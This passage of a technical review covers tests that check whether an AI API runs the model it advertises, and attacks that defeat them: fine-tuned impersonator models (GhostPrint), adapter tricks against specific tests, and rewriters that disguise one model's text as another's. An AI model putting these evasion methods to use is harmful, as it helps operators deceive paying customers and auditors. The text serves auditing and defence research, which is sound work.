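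To check whether 3 is unusually high, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sources and recalculate. If both sources have the same distribution, the real grouping should look like any other. The p-value is the share of groupings that score at least as high as the real one. Four replies can form two pairs in only three ways, which score 3, 0 and −3, so the p-value is 1/3, too high to conclude anything. Ten replies from each source allow 92,378 groupings, and software tries a random selection of them. The tester reports a difference if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, which is also the rate of false alarms.

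A test's power is the share of real differences that it detects. Using ten replies to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words.) Power to detect fine-tuning exceeded 50% after one pass through 1,000 examples. Auditing a commercial service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

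Those figures apply when the tester can compare tokens. Many services return only text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers also ran the test on characters. With Llama-3.1-8B as the claimed model, the character version always detected a switch to an unrelated model or to a 4-bit copy. It detected a switch to the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time and to an 8-bit copy 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

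Cai and colleagues found that even the token version of the test had less than 20% power, and usually close to 5%, against 8-bit copies of the smaller models they tried. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had described the token version as strong against 8-bit copies, but they averaged over models of different sizes, which may have hidden poor results on the small ones.

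### Ranking one reply among many

A tester pays for each reply from a service but can generate replies from a local model almost for free. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send 100 different prompts to the service, once each, and generate 100 replies to each prompt on a local copy of the claimed model.

They then give every reply a score. At each position in the reply, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so more predictable replies score lower. For example, a reply whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 10 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 2.30)/4 = 0.85.

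Next, they find where the service's reply falls among the m local ones:

r = (number of local replies with a lower score + U × number of ties) / m

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the claimed model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a model that makes odder choices, the values will bunch near 1.

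The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n values, sorted from lowest to highest, depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The four values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give ω² = 0.02. The values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.38. The tester converts ω² into a p-value and reports a difference if the p-value is below 5%.

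The researchers compared this test with MMD, using 100 queries for each. They replaced a varying share of the service's replies with those of a quantised copy and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
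| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Both tests work moderately well on 4-bit copies and hardly at all on 8-bit ones. Larger changes are easier to detect. The rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 at detecting hidden system prompts that instructed the model to ignore its safety training.

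The rank-based test is also less sensitive to harmless differences in formatting. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. With the space missing, MMD reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test reported one 19% of the time. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

Zhu and colleagues presented a test at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 that uses ordinary user requests as prompts. An operator would therefore struggle to recognise the prompts and answer them with the real model, but the researchers did not try the test against an operator who knew exactly how it worked. The test also requires a local copy of the claimed model, which rules out closed models.

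The five main tests described so far take only text from the suspect service, but they differ in what the tester must have beforehand.

| Test | Needed beforehand | Queries to the service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Labelled replies from every candidate | 8 | 95.3% correct among 42 models |
| Writing habits (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 replies from every candidate | 1 | 97.1% correct among 5 models |
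| Integer sequences (Meng and colleagues) | About 70 sequences per candidate on average | 1 | 92.7% correct among 51 models |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 replies from the claimed model | 250 | Median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | The claimed model's weights | 100 | Average power of 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies |

The percentages for the first three tests are not comparable with those for the last two, because telling Claude from Gemini is much easier than telling a model from its own quantised copy. None of the five results involves an operator who trained a model to imitate another.

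### How many replies a test needs

A good enough imitation defeats every possible test on a small budget, however clever the test. Suppose an operator claims to run Birch but runs an impersonator. Let P be the distribution of Birch's replies and Q the distribution of the impersonator's, and write Pⁿ and Qⁿ for the distributions of n independent replies. Any test amounts to a set A of possible collections of replies for which it reports a match. Its true-positive rate is the probability that Birch's replies fall in A, and its false-positive rate is the probability that the impersonator's do. Therefore

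TPR − FPR = Pⁿ(A) − Qⁿ(A) ≤ TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The left-hand side is the test's advantage over guessing, which is 0 for a test that ignores the replies and 1 for a perfect test.

Suppose Birch answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%, and the impersonator's figures are 55%, 33% and 12%. The best test on one reply reports a match if the answer is "Yes". It has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 55%, so its advantage is 0.05, which equals the total variation distance.

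Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this inequality to study whether anyone can tell human writing from machine writing, but it holds for any two sources of text. They also note that the likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit. This test calculates how probable the replies are under P and under Q, and reports a match if the probability under P is higher.

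Total variation is hard to calculate for n replies at once. Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier to work with:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the example above it is about 0.0054 nats. The divergence between n independent replies is simply n times the divergence between single replies. A result called Pinsker's inequality then turns it into a limit on total variation. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) combines the two steps in a problem about human raters, and the same reasoning gives

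TPR − FPR ≤ √(n · KL(P‖Q) / 2)

The table covers an impersonator that diverges from Birch by 0.001 nats per reply. For several budgets, it shows the largest possible advantage and the highest true-positive rate possible for a tester who accepts 5% false positives.

| Replies | Largest possible advantage | Highest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 27% |
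| 250 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 76% |

At 2,000 replies the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) gives another inequality that remains useful with more replies. It implies that an identity test's false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to at least ½ exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)). To keep both errors at 1% or less against this impersonator, a tester needs at least 3,200 replies.

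The limit depends on n multiplied by the divergence. A prompt on which the two models diverge a hundred times as much as usual can therefore provide as much evidence as a hundred ordinary ones, which is why Pasquini and colleagues put so much effort into choosing theirs. An impersonator has to match the protected model on the prompts the tester will send, and it may not know which those are. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that, unless the two models' output distributions are identical, the best possible test approaches certainty of detecting the impersonator as replies accumulate.

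### Long replies and missing likelihoods

A divergence of 0.001 nats is very small for a long reply. Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum:

log(P(y)/Q(y)) = Σₜ log( P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Averaging both sides over Birch's replies gives the chain rule for divergence. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token.

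Suppose the impersonator's divergence from Birch is 0.001 nats per token and each reply is 500 tokens long. The divergence is then 0.5 nats per reply, or 10 nats for 20 replies. The two error rates must add up to at least ½ exp(−10), or about 0.00002, so an almost perfect test may be possible. If each of the 20 replies were one token long, no test could have an advantage above 0.10. To keep the divergence of a 500-token reply down to 0.001 nats, the impersonator would have to average no more than 0.000002 nats per token.

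Only the likelihood-ratio test uses all of this evidence, and it requires the token probabilities of both models. A tester who suspects a reseller of an open-weight model can calculate P but usually doesn't know which substitute to calculate Q for. A customer of a closed model can calculate neither. Testers can't practically estimate the probabilities by counting 50-token replies, because Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ sequences of that length, and a tester might never see the same reply twice.

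Practical tests therefore reduce each reply to something simpler, and doing so can only lose information. The similarity measure in Model Equality Testing is a clear case. Counting matching positions makes MMD² equal to

Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) is how often the claimed model puts token v in position i, and Qᵢ(v) is the same for the service. The test takes no account of how the tokens combine. Suppose one model writes "black cat" half the time and "white dog" the other half, while another writes "black dog" and "white cat". The two never give the same reply, so a single reply would be enough to tell them apart. But each word is equally common in each position, so the MMD is exactly zero.

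The rank-based test reduces each reply to one number, so an impersonator could pass it with quite different text if its scores had the right distribution. A classifier can use richer features but has to learn them from a limited set of examples, so chance-level accuracy on 8-bit copies doesn't prove that their output is statistically identical to the original's. Cai and colleagues' accuracy figures have a standard error of about one percentage point, so a classifier that was really right 51% of the time would have looked no different from guessing. A tester could still use such a classifier by taking a majority vote over about 6,800 independent replies, which would bring both error rates down to 5%.

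### When the genuine model varies

Log-probabilities avoid much of this loss, because a tester can compare the service's numbers directly with those of a local copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method they examined, provided the service allows it. They also found that the log-probabilities of the first 20 tokens differed between two types of Nvidia chip and between software packages for running models, even when the weights were the same.

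The variation can change the text even when a model always picks its most likely token, which in theory should produce the same reply everywhere. The researchers sent 100 prompts to several services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on that setting, and none of the replies exactly matched those from their own computers. A tester who required identical text would have accused every service.

Cruder checks allow for this noise but miss subtle substitutions. Cai and colleagues tested models and their 8-bit copies on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its copy 77.8%. An operator could attribute a gap this small to a different temperature setting. The researchers also asked models about their own size and precision, and fewer than 5% of the answers were correct. They concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined operator, and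 suggested using secure hardware to prove which model is running.

Noise also affects how many replies a tester needs. The earlier limit was calculated for a single distribution P, but Birch's distribution varies slightly with the chips and software it runs on, and a fair test must accept every version. With few replies, this hardly matters. When Zhu and colleagues compared copies of the same model on two types of chip, their test reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With many thousands of replies, a test sensitive enough to detect a divergence of 0.001 nats might also detect a change of chip and wrongly flag an honest operator. To avoid this, the tester has to raise the tolerance, and an impersonator that stays within it will pass however many replies the tester collects.

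## Fine-tuning a weaker model to pass as a stronger one

Zhang, Li and Wang built a kind of impersonator that those tests had not been tried on. In their method, GhostPrint, an operator advertises a strong model, such as Qwen2-7B, but runs a weaker one that it has fine-tuned to answer like the strong one. They tried GhostPrint against LLMmap, Model Equality Testing and the writing-habits classifier of Sun and colleagues.

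In this attack, the operator knows which kind of test its customers use and what kind of prompts the test sends, but not the exact prompts. It can collect the strong model's replies to similar prompts. It can't query the tester's classifier, so it trains a substitute. Retraining the whole weak model would reduce the savings from running it, so the operator trains only a low-rank adapter. These assumptions suit published tests such as LLMmap, whose prompts anyone can download, but they are less realistic for a tester who writes new prompts and keeps them private.

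### What a small adapter can copy

Zhang, Li and Wang proved three results about a single layer, simplified to a matrix that turns one list of numbers, x, into another. Let W be the strong model's matrix, W′ the weak model's and R = W − W′ the difference between them. The adapter adds a matrix AB to W′. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act, and the rank of AB is at most r, the width of the adapter. After training, the remaining error on an input x is

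Wx − (W′ + AB)x = (R − AB)x

The first result is about an operator who wants to match the strong layer on every input. The singular values of R, σ₁(R) ≥ σ₂(R) ≥ …, measure how strongly R acts in each of its directions. The best adapter of rank at most r cancels the r largest, and its largest error over all inputs of length 1 is then exactly σᵣ₊₁(R). If R has rank greater than r, this error is above zero, and no adapter of rank at most r can reduce it further.

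The operator does better if it only needs to match the strong layer on the tester's prompts. Suppose the inputs average zero, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be their variances along their main directions. The second result is that some adapter brings the average squared error down to at most

σ₁(R)² · (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

When nearly all the variation in the prompts lies along r directions or fewer, this is close to zero.

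The third result assumes a weaker test, which measures the layer's output only after it is multiplied by a matrix Cᵀ that may discard most of the information. Fine-tuning can reduce the worst-case error that this test measures to σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR), but no lower. That error is zero if C has rank r or less.

A layer with three inputs and three outputs illustrates all three results. Suppose the adapter has rank 1 and the weak layer's outputs fall short of the strong layer's by 3x₁, 2x₂ and x₃, so the singular values of R are 3, 2 and 1. To match the strong layer as closely as possible across all inputs, the operator uses the adapter to remove the 3x₁ gap, which leaves a worst-case error of 2.

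Now suppose x₃ has a variance of 1 across the tester's prompts, while x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 0.01. The average squared error without an adapter is 9 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.13. Cancelling the 3 only reduces the average to 1.04. Cancelling the error in x₃ reduces it to 0.13, although an unusual input could still produce an error of 3.

Finally, suppose the test checks only the sum of the three outputs, so that C has rank 1. The weak layer's sum is too low by 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. The adapter can add that amount to the first output, which makes the sum right for every input. The individual outputs can still be wrong. When x₂ is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the first output is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low.

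### What the proofs leave open

Zhang, Li and Wang conclude that perfect spoofing is "globally impossible" but "locally trivial" under realistic limits on the tester. Their proofs support a narrower claim, because they cover one matrix, while a language model has hundreds with non-linear steps in between. Adapters in several layers might compensate for one another's errors, so a lower bound on each layer's error is not a lower bound on the whole model's error. The proofs also subtract W′ from W, which requires matrices of the same shape, but layers in a 2-billion-parameter model are usually narrower than those in a 7-billion-parameter one.

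The paper guarantees only that the floor is at least the smallest non-zero singular value of R. That value could be tiny, and an error that small in one layer might never change a token. The paper also assumes that the rank of W exceeds the rank of W′ by more than r. Two full-rank matrices of the same size never satisfy that condition, but the argument works whenever R has rank greater than r, which is far more common.

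The error has a floor only because the adapter is small. An operator who retrains every weight in the layer can add R itself and reduce the error to zero, so the first result applies only to imitation with a small adapter.

The third result shows that a suitable adapter exists, but an operator who sees only the strong model's text cannot calculate it directly. Real tests also use sampled text and often pass it through a deep network, which no single matrix C can represent. Experiments are needed to find out whether imitation works against such tests.

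### Impersonation within a family

The operator first trains the adapter on the strong model's replies to prompts like the tester's. It can also train on the strong model's token probabilities if it can see them, but the attack works without them. The weak model then writes several replies to each prompt, and the operator uses the stand-in test to pick the one most like the strong model's and trains on it. This selection step raised success against the writing-habits classifier by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

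The researchers paired a weak and a strong model from each of three families: Gemma-1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion) and Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion). They used 80% of the prompts for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the target success rate, the share of attempts in which the test accepted the model as the strong one. Each cell shows the weak model's rate before and after training, with the real strong model's rate in brackets.

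| Pair | LLMmap | Writing habits | Model Equality Testing, 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

The attack worked best against LLMmap, which accepted the Gemma impersonator slightly more often than the real model. This version of LLMmap chose among 52 models from a single reply, whereas Pasquini and colleagues used eight. The test prompts were new to the impersonator, but they came from the same published set of 800 as the training prompts, so they were probably not very different.

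The writing-habits classifier was harder to fool when both models came from the same family. For Phi-3, the operator could fool it 70.5% of the time without any training, by putting five of the strong model's replies into the weak model's prompt as examples. The trained adapter fooled it 64% of the time.

The figures for Model Equality Testing reflect the small budget more than the attack. The test received ten replies to a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues used 250 replies to 25 prompts. With so little evidence, it accepted the unmodified Phi-3 model 43% of the time. Each rate also comes from only 30 trials, which drew repeatedly on the same pool of replies. Training raised the number of passes from 2 to 7 for Gemma and from 13 to 18 for Phi-3. For Qwen2 the number rose only from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance.

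### Impersonation across families

An operator might also want a cheap model from one developer to pass as an expensive model from another. The results for this case were much more uneven.

| Pair | LLMmap | Writing habits | Model Equality Testing, 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B as Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% (80%) | 1% → 95% (100%) | 0% → 33% (97%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B as Gemma-1.1-7B | 0% → 6% (97%) | 1% → 97% (99%) | 0% → 7% (87%) |

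Fine-tuning almost never fooled LLMmap. Zhang, Li and Wang attribute the difficulty to differences in style and vocabulary between model families. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning fooled the writing-habits classifier, which relies on style, far more often across families than within them.

The number of models a classifier can choose from probably matters. The writing-habits classifier in this study could choose only between the unmodified weak model and the strong one. Models from different families differ in obvious ways, so once training has removed the weak model's most obvious habits, the only other label is the strong model. LLMmap had 52 labels, so a reply that no longer looks like Gemma-1.1-2B could be closer to any of 50 other models than to Qwen2-7B.

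Sun and colleagues found evidence of both effects. They trained a classifier on five models, leaving out Grok, and then showed it Grok's replies. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT, although nobody had trained Grok to pass this test. They also fine-tuned two unrelated base models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Before fine-tuning, a classifier could tell the two apart with 96.5% accuracy; afterward, its accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning on shared data evidently removes most of the stylistic difference between families, but not all of it.

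That remaining difference is of little use to most testers. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on replies from the fine-tuned models themselves, but a customer who suspects an impersonator doesn't have a labelled sample of its replies to train one on.

The researchers also tried models of similar size, where the operator would save little money. Qwen2-1.5B passed as Gemma-1.1-2B on LLMmap 38% of the time, but the reverse worked only 4% of the time. Nobody has explained the difference.

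### One impersonator against several tests

Each figure in the within-family table is the best result that any variant of the impersonator achieved on that test, and no single variant achieved them all. The researchers trained the variants on different prompts, and also varied whether they learned token probabilities and from which model. The paper's text gives 18 variants per family, but its full results list six per family and 18 in total.

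For Gemma, the variant that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the writing-habits classifier only 31% of the time and Model Equality Testing 13% of the time. The variant that did best on those two tests passed LLMmap 19% of the time. For Phi-3, the variant that passed Model Equality Testing 60% of the time never passed LLMmap. An operator would have to choose a variant before learning which test a customer planned to use. Picking the best result afterwards also favours lucky results, especially with only 30 trials.

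The researchers dealt with this problem by training a separate adapter for each test and combining them in one model, which weights the adapters according to the input. The combined Gemma model passed the three tests 86%, 55% and 17% of the time. The rates were 81%, 58% and 27% for Qwen2, and 77%, 51% and 53% for Phi-3. Each combined model came close to the best separate results on all three tests.

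A tester could respond by requiring a service to pass all three tests. If the tests erred independently, the combined impersonators would pass about 8% of the time for Gemma, 12% for Qwen2 and 21% for Phi-3, while the real strong models would pass about 91%, 77% and 68% of the time. This rule would therefore catch most of these impersonators, but it would also reject the real Phi-3 about a third of the time.

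Preparing for one test sometimes helped against another. One Qwen2 variant trained only on LLMmap's prompts passed the writing-habits classifier 71% of the time, compared with 7% for the unmodified model. Training for the other tests helped less against LLMmap. When the researchers left the LLMmap adapter out of the combined models, Gemma and Qwen2 passed LLMmap 20% of the time and Phi-3 never did. Without an adapter trained for Model Equality Testing, the Qwen2 and Phi-3 impersonators passed that test 23% and 43% of the time, no better than the 33% and 43% for the unmodified models. The researchers nevertheless cited these results as evidence that imitation skills carry over.

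### What happens with more replies

Zhang, Li and Wang gave Model Equality Testing up to 1,000 replies, 20 to each of 50 prompts. With all 1,000, it rejected every impersonator.

The Phi-3 model with combined adapters took the most prompts to detect. With ten replies per prompt, it passed more than half of the time until the tester used over 30 prompts (300 replies). The best Phi-3 model with a single adapter fell below half at 20 prompts (200 replies). Combining the adapters made no clear difference for Gemma and Qwen2.

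The paper also reports a mean p-value of 0.086 for the combined Phi-3 model at a "strong budget", and describes this as the first time the test failed to detect an impersonator. It doesn't define that budget. The budget is unlikely to be the full 1,000 replies, because the paper says the test rejected every adapter at that size. It may be the test's default of 100 replies, which the paper elsewhere calls "intermediate".

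A mean p-value above 0.05 doesn't imply that the impersonator usually passed, whatever the budget. If nine trials had a p-value of 0.01 and a tenth had 0.77, the mean would be 0.086, but the impersonator would have failed nine of the ten trials.

Many customers can afford to collect 1,000 replies for frequent checks, although Zhang, Li and Wang argue that this is too expensive. Gao and colleagues audited services for less than a dollar with one set of prompts. A customer could also spread the queries over several weeks of ordinary use, provided the operator did not change the model during that time.

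### Newer models and unfamiliar prompts

The three model families date from 2024, and the largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters. The researchers call testing larger models, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, an important next step. Customers now buy access to much newer models. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a test published after the attack to audit services selling two of them, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

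Their test runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are. Let sₜ be the surprisal of token t, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Let Hₜ be the surprisal that the claimed model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The score for a reply is

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

The researchers first choose the temperature that brings the scores as a group closest to zero, which allows for honest differences in settings. They then count the replies that still score above 3. With 200 requests, they tried to detect services that swapped one reply in ten for another model's. They succeeded at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings.

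None of those substitutes had been trained to imitate anything. Fine-tuning a substitute on the strong model's replies should reduce the number of surprising tokens, so it might weaken this test, but nobody has published the experiment. One substitute was hard to detect even without this training. When the developer's own platform served Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long replies, even when it wrote a quarter of them. The test detected the same model much more easily when another company served it.

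Unfamiliar prompts are a more direct obstacle, because the attack depends on knowing what the tester will ask. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried similar fine-tuning against a test based on which tools a model chooses. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, records which one it picks, and compares its choices with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to copy the tool choices of Qwen2.5-7B in 48 scenarios.

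The impersonator passed the test on the scenarios it was trained on (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This suggests that it had memorised particular choices without acquiring the larger model's general preferences. However, this is only one pair of models, and the impersonator would have passed on the new scenarios too at the stricter 1% level.

Prompting did no better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to behave like GPT-4o, then gave it a summary of the larger model's tool choices, then added examples. The test rejected the imitation every time. The measured difference grew from 0.000064 with no help to 0.000082 with examples, so the extra information made the imitation slightly worse.

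### Capability as a check on imitation

An impersonator can copy a strong model's style without becoming any better at maths. Zhang, Li and Wang tested their models on three standard benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and ARC-Challenge (science exam questions). Fine-tuning did little damage to the weak models, which they present as a success, but the same results show how a customer could catch an impersonator. Each cell below gives the weak model's score before and after training, then the strong model's in brackets.

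| Pair | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 2B as 7B | 37.9 → 38.1 (58.7) | 10.7 → 8.7 (49.6) | 45.0 → 44.5 (56.8) |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 55.6 → 55.4 (70.7) | 55.4 → 55.8 (72.9) | 43.5 → 45.0 (62.1) |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 70.4 → 69.7 (78.1) | 80.4 → 78.0 (85.5) | 63.0 → 62.8 (66.4) |

The number of questions a customer needs depends on the gap. If the strong model answers a share p of the questions correctly and the impersonator a share q, keeping both error rates at about 5% takes roughly

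n ≈ 2.7 · (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

questions. On GSM8K, this comes to about 10 questions for the Gemma pair, 80 for Qwen2 and 280 for Phi-3. On ARC-Challenge, the Phi-3 pair would need about 1,900. A capability test can therefore be very cheap when the substitute is much weaker, and impractical when it is nearly as good.

Whether a test can tell two models apart depends as much on which questions it asks as on how many. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of closed models. LLMmap matched the replies from one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers ran both models themselves, the two models scored almost the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was wider on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition,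 where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to about four correct answers against one.

Capability tests can also raise doubts about a service that passes an identity test. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers the researchers examined. On medical exam questions, however, the official service scored 83.8% and the resellers about 37%. The researchers could not establish the cause, which might have been a different model or a fault in how the resellers ran the right one.

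Some developers publish scores for this kind of comparison. Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 with a tool for checking whether other companies run the model properly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the official service's results, including 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. A much lower score from another host is grounds to suspect a substitution, although a software error could also cause it. The AIME also does little to distinguish Kimi from other models that score close to 100%. The most useful questions are those that the strong model usually gets right and the likely substitute usually gets wrong.

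*KBF* (2026) describes another test, built from facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers are stable but sometimes wrong. The consistent mistakes help identify the model because a more knowledgeable one would not make them. To imitate these answers, a substitute would have to learn which obscure facts the claimed model gets right and which errors it repeats.

An operator could also prepare for capability tests by training the weak model on public benchmarks, or by recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the strong model. New questions that resemble a customer's ordinary work would be harder to prepare for.

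*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on a stronger model's replies improved their style, persona and willingness to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. Developers have since used distillation to pass on some reasoning ability too, as with the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models that Yang and colleagues tested. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for every kind of training. The 2023 paper also warned that a developer whose base model is already as good as a rival's can easily copy the rival's persona and behaviour. The two models would then score about the same on a benchmark, and the customer would need another way to tell them apart.

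## Rewriting text so that it looks like another model's

An operator can also leave its model's weights unchanged and pass each reply through a second model that rewrites it. Yuan and colleagues built such a rewriter and tested it on summaries. Different models' summaries of the same document cover the same content, so a classifier has to rely mostly on style to tell them apart.

### A rewriter and the classifiers it has to fool

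The researchers asked four small, cheap commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini) to summarise news stories, scientific papers, chat dialogues and how-to articles. For each type of document, the attacker and the tester had separate collections of 1,200 documents each. The tester used its collection to train four classifiers of different designs to identify which model wrote a summary. The classifiers were right about unaltered summaries 85.9% of the time on average, ranging from 76% for dialogues to 97% for scientific papers.

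The attacker knew which four models were involved but never queried the tester's classifiers or saw their training data. Instead, the attacker trained a stand-in classifier on separately collected data. The attacker then used a large open-weight model to draft rewrites, selected those that the stand-in rated closest to the target model's style, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. In use, this smaller model receives only a summary and the names of the source and target models.

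Classifiers gave the rewriter's text the target label 60.8% of the time on average: 70% on news, 67% on how-to articles, 58% on dialogues and 47% on papers. The average was 50.7% for its large teacher model and 33.1% for the best of six earlier rewriting methods. On news, the rewriter's rate ranged from 61% to 78% across classifiers, so it had not simply learned the quirks of its stand-in classifier.

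Many of the changes are ordinary. One GPT summary, about a customer who found a sink plug in a salad, was rewritten in short sentences with phrases such as "He also stated". All four classifiers then attributed it to Gemini.

Four of the six earlier methods simply prompt a language model to change the style, and prompting also seems to work poorly for imitating people. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that prompting GPT-4o to rewrite texts in the style of particular human authors did not evade the methods that check authorship.

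### The gap between disguise and impersonation

Across all the methods in the study, disguise succeeded between 61% and 86% of the time and impersonation between 20% and 61%. The last column below is the impersonation rate divided by the disguise rate, which gives the share of disguised texts that were attributed to the intended model.

| Rewriter | Left the source label | Reached the target | Reached the target, if it left |
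|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser with no target (DIPPER) | 61.3% | 20.4% | 33% |
| Best earlier method | 75.2% | 33.1% | 44% |
| Large rewriter | 80.8% | 50.7% | 63% |
| Small rewriter | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |

DIPPER paraphrases a text without being given a target model to imitate. Yuan and colleagues scored each of its paraphrases against all three possible targets, so its impersonation rate is exactly a third of its disguise rate. This provides a baseline for untargeted rewriting, and the best earlier method does only a little better. That method's disguise rate is about 10 points below the small rewriter's, but its impersonation rate is almost 28 points below.

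A list of only four labels also makes impersonation easier, and the study does not show how far the small rewriter's rate would fall with a longer list.

### Claude as a target

Some models are much harder to imitate than others. The small rewriter's texts passed as Claude's 39.7% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three targets. The rate for Claude ranged from 70% on news to 5% on scientific papers. The choice of target accounted for 83% of the variation between source–target pairs, and the choice of source for 17%.

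Layout may explain part of Claude's result on papers. In one published example, Claude summarises a physics paper under numbered headings with bullet points, while Gemini writes plain paragraphs. The researchers based their style instructions on news summaries and reused them for the other documents, so the instructions may have included little about headings and lists. The rewriter also had a limit of 256 tokens, which is tight for a structured summary of a paper.

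Making text stop looking like Claude's was easier than making it look like a particular other model's. To make Claude's summary of the physics paper look like Gemini's, the rewriter removed the headings and bullets and produced one dense paragraph. Three of the four classifiers attributed the result to GPT, and the fourth attributed it to Grok.

### A label for open models

The researchers then gave the classifiers a fifth label and rescored the same news rewrites. Adding a label for human writing made no difference, and the small rewriter still reached its target 70.4% of the time. The rate fell to 41.4% with a label for Gemma, an open-weight model, and to 48.0% with one for Qwen.

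A second rewriter, built on Qwen, did even worse than the small rewriter with the Gemma label. Its rate fell from 61% to 19%, and the classifiers attributed 72% of its texts to Gemma. The small rewriter is itself a Gemma model, which could explain its own result but not the Qwen rewriter's. The two labels seem to reflect something that rewrites by open models have in common.

A reseller that runs an open model and sells it as a commercial one would face a test like this. To simulate this, the researchers had a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model write the summaries and kept Gemma on the list of labels. After further training on Gemma's summaries, the small rewriter passed them off as the chosen commercial model's 68.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the large rewriter. Rewriting on a cheap rented graphics card added about 3% to the cost of producing the summaries.

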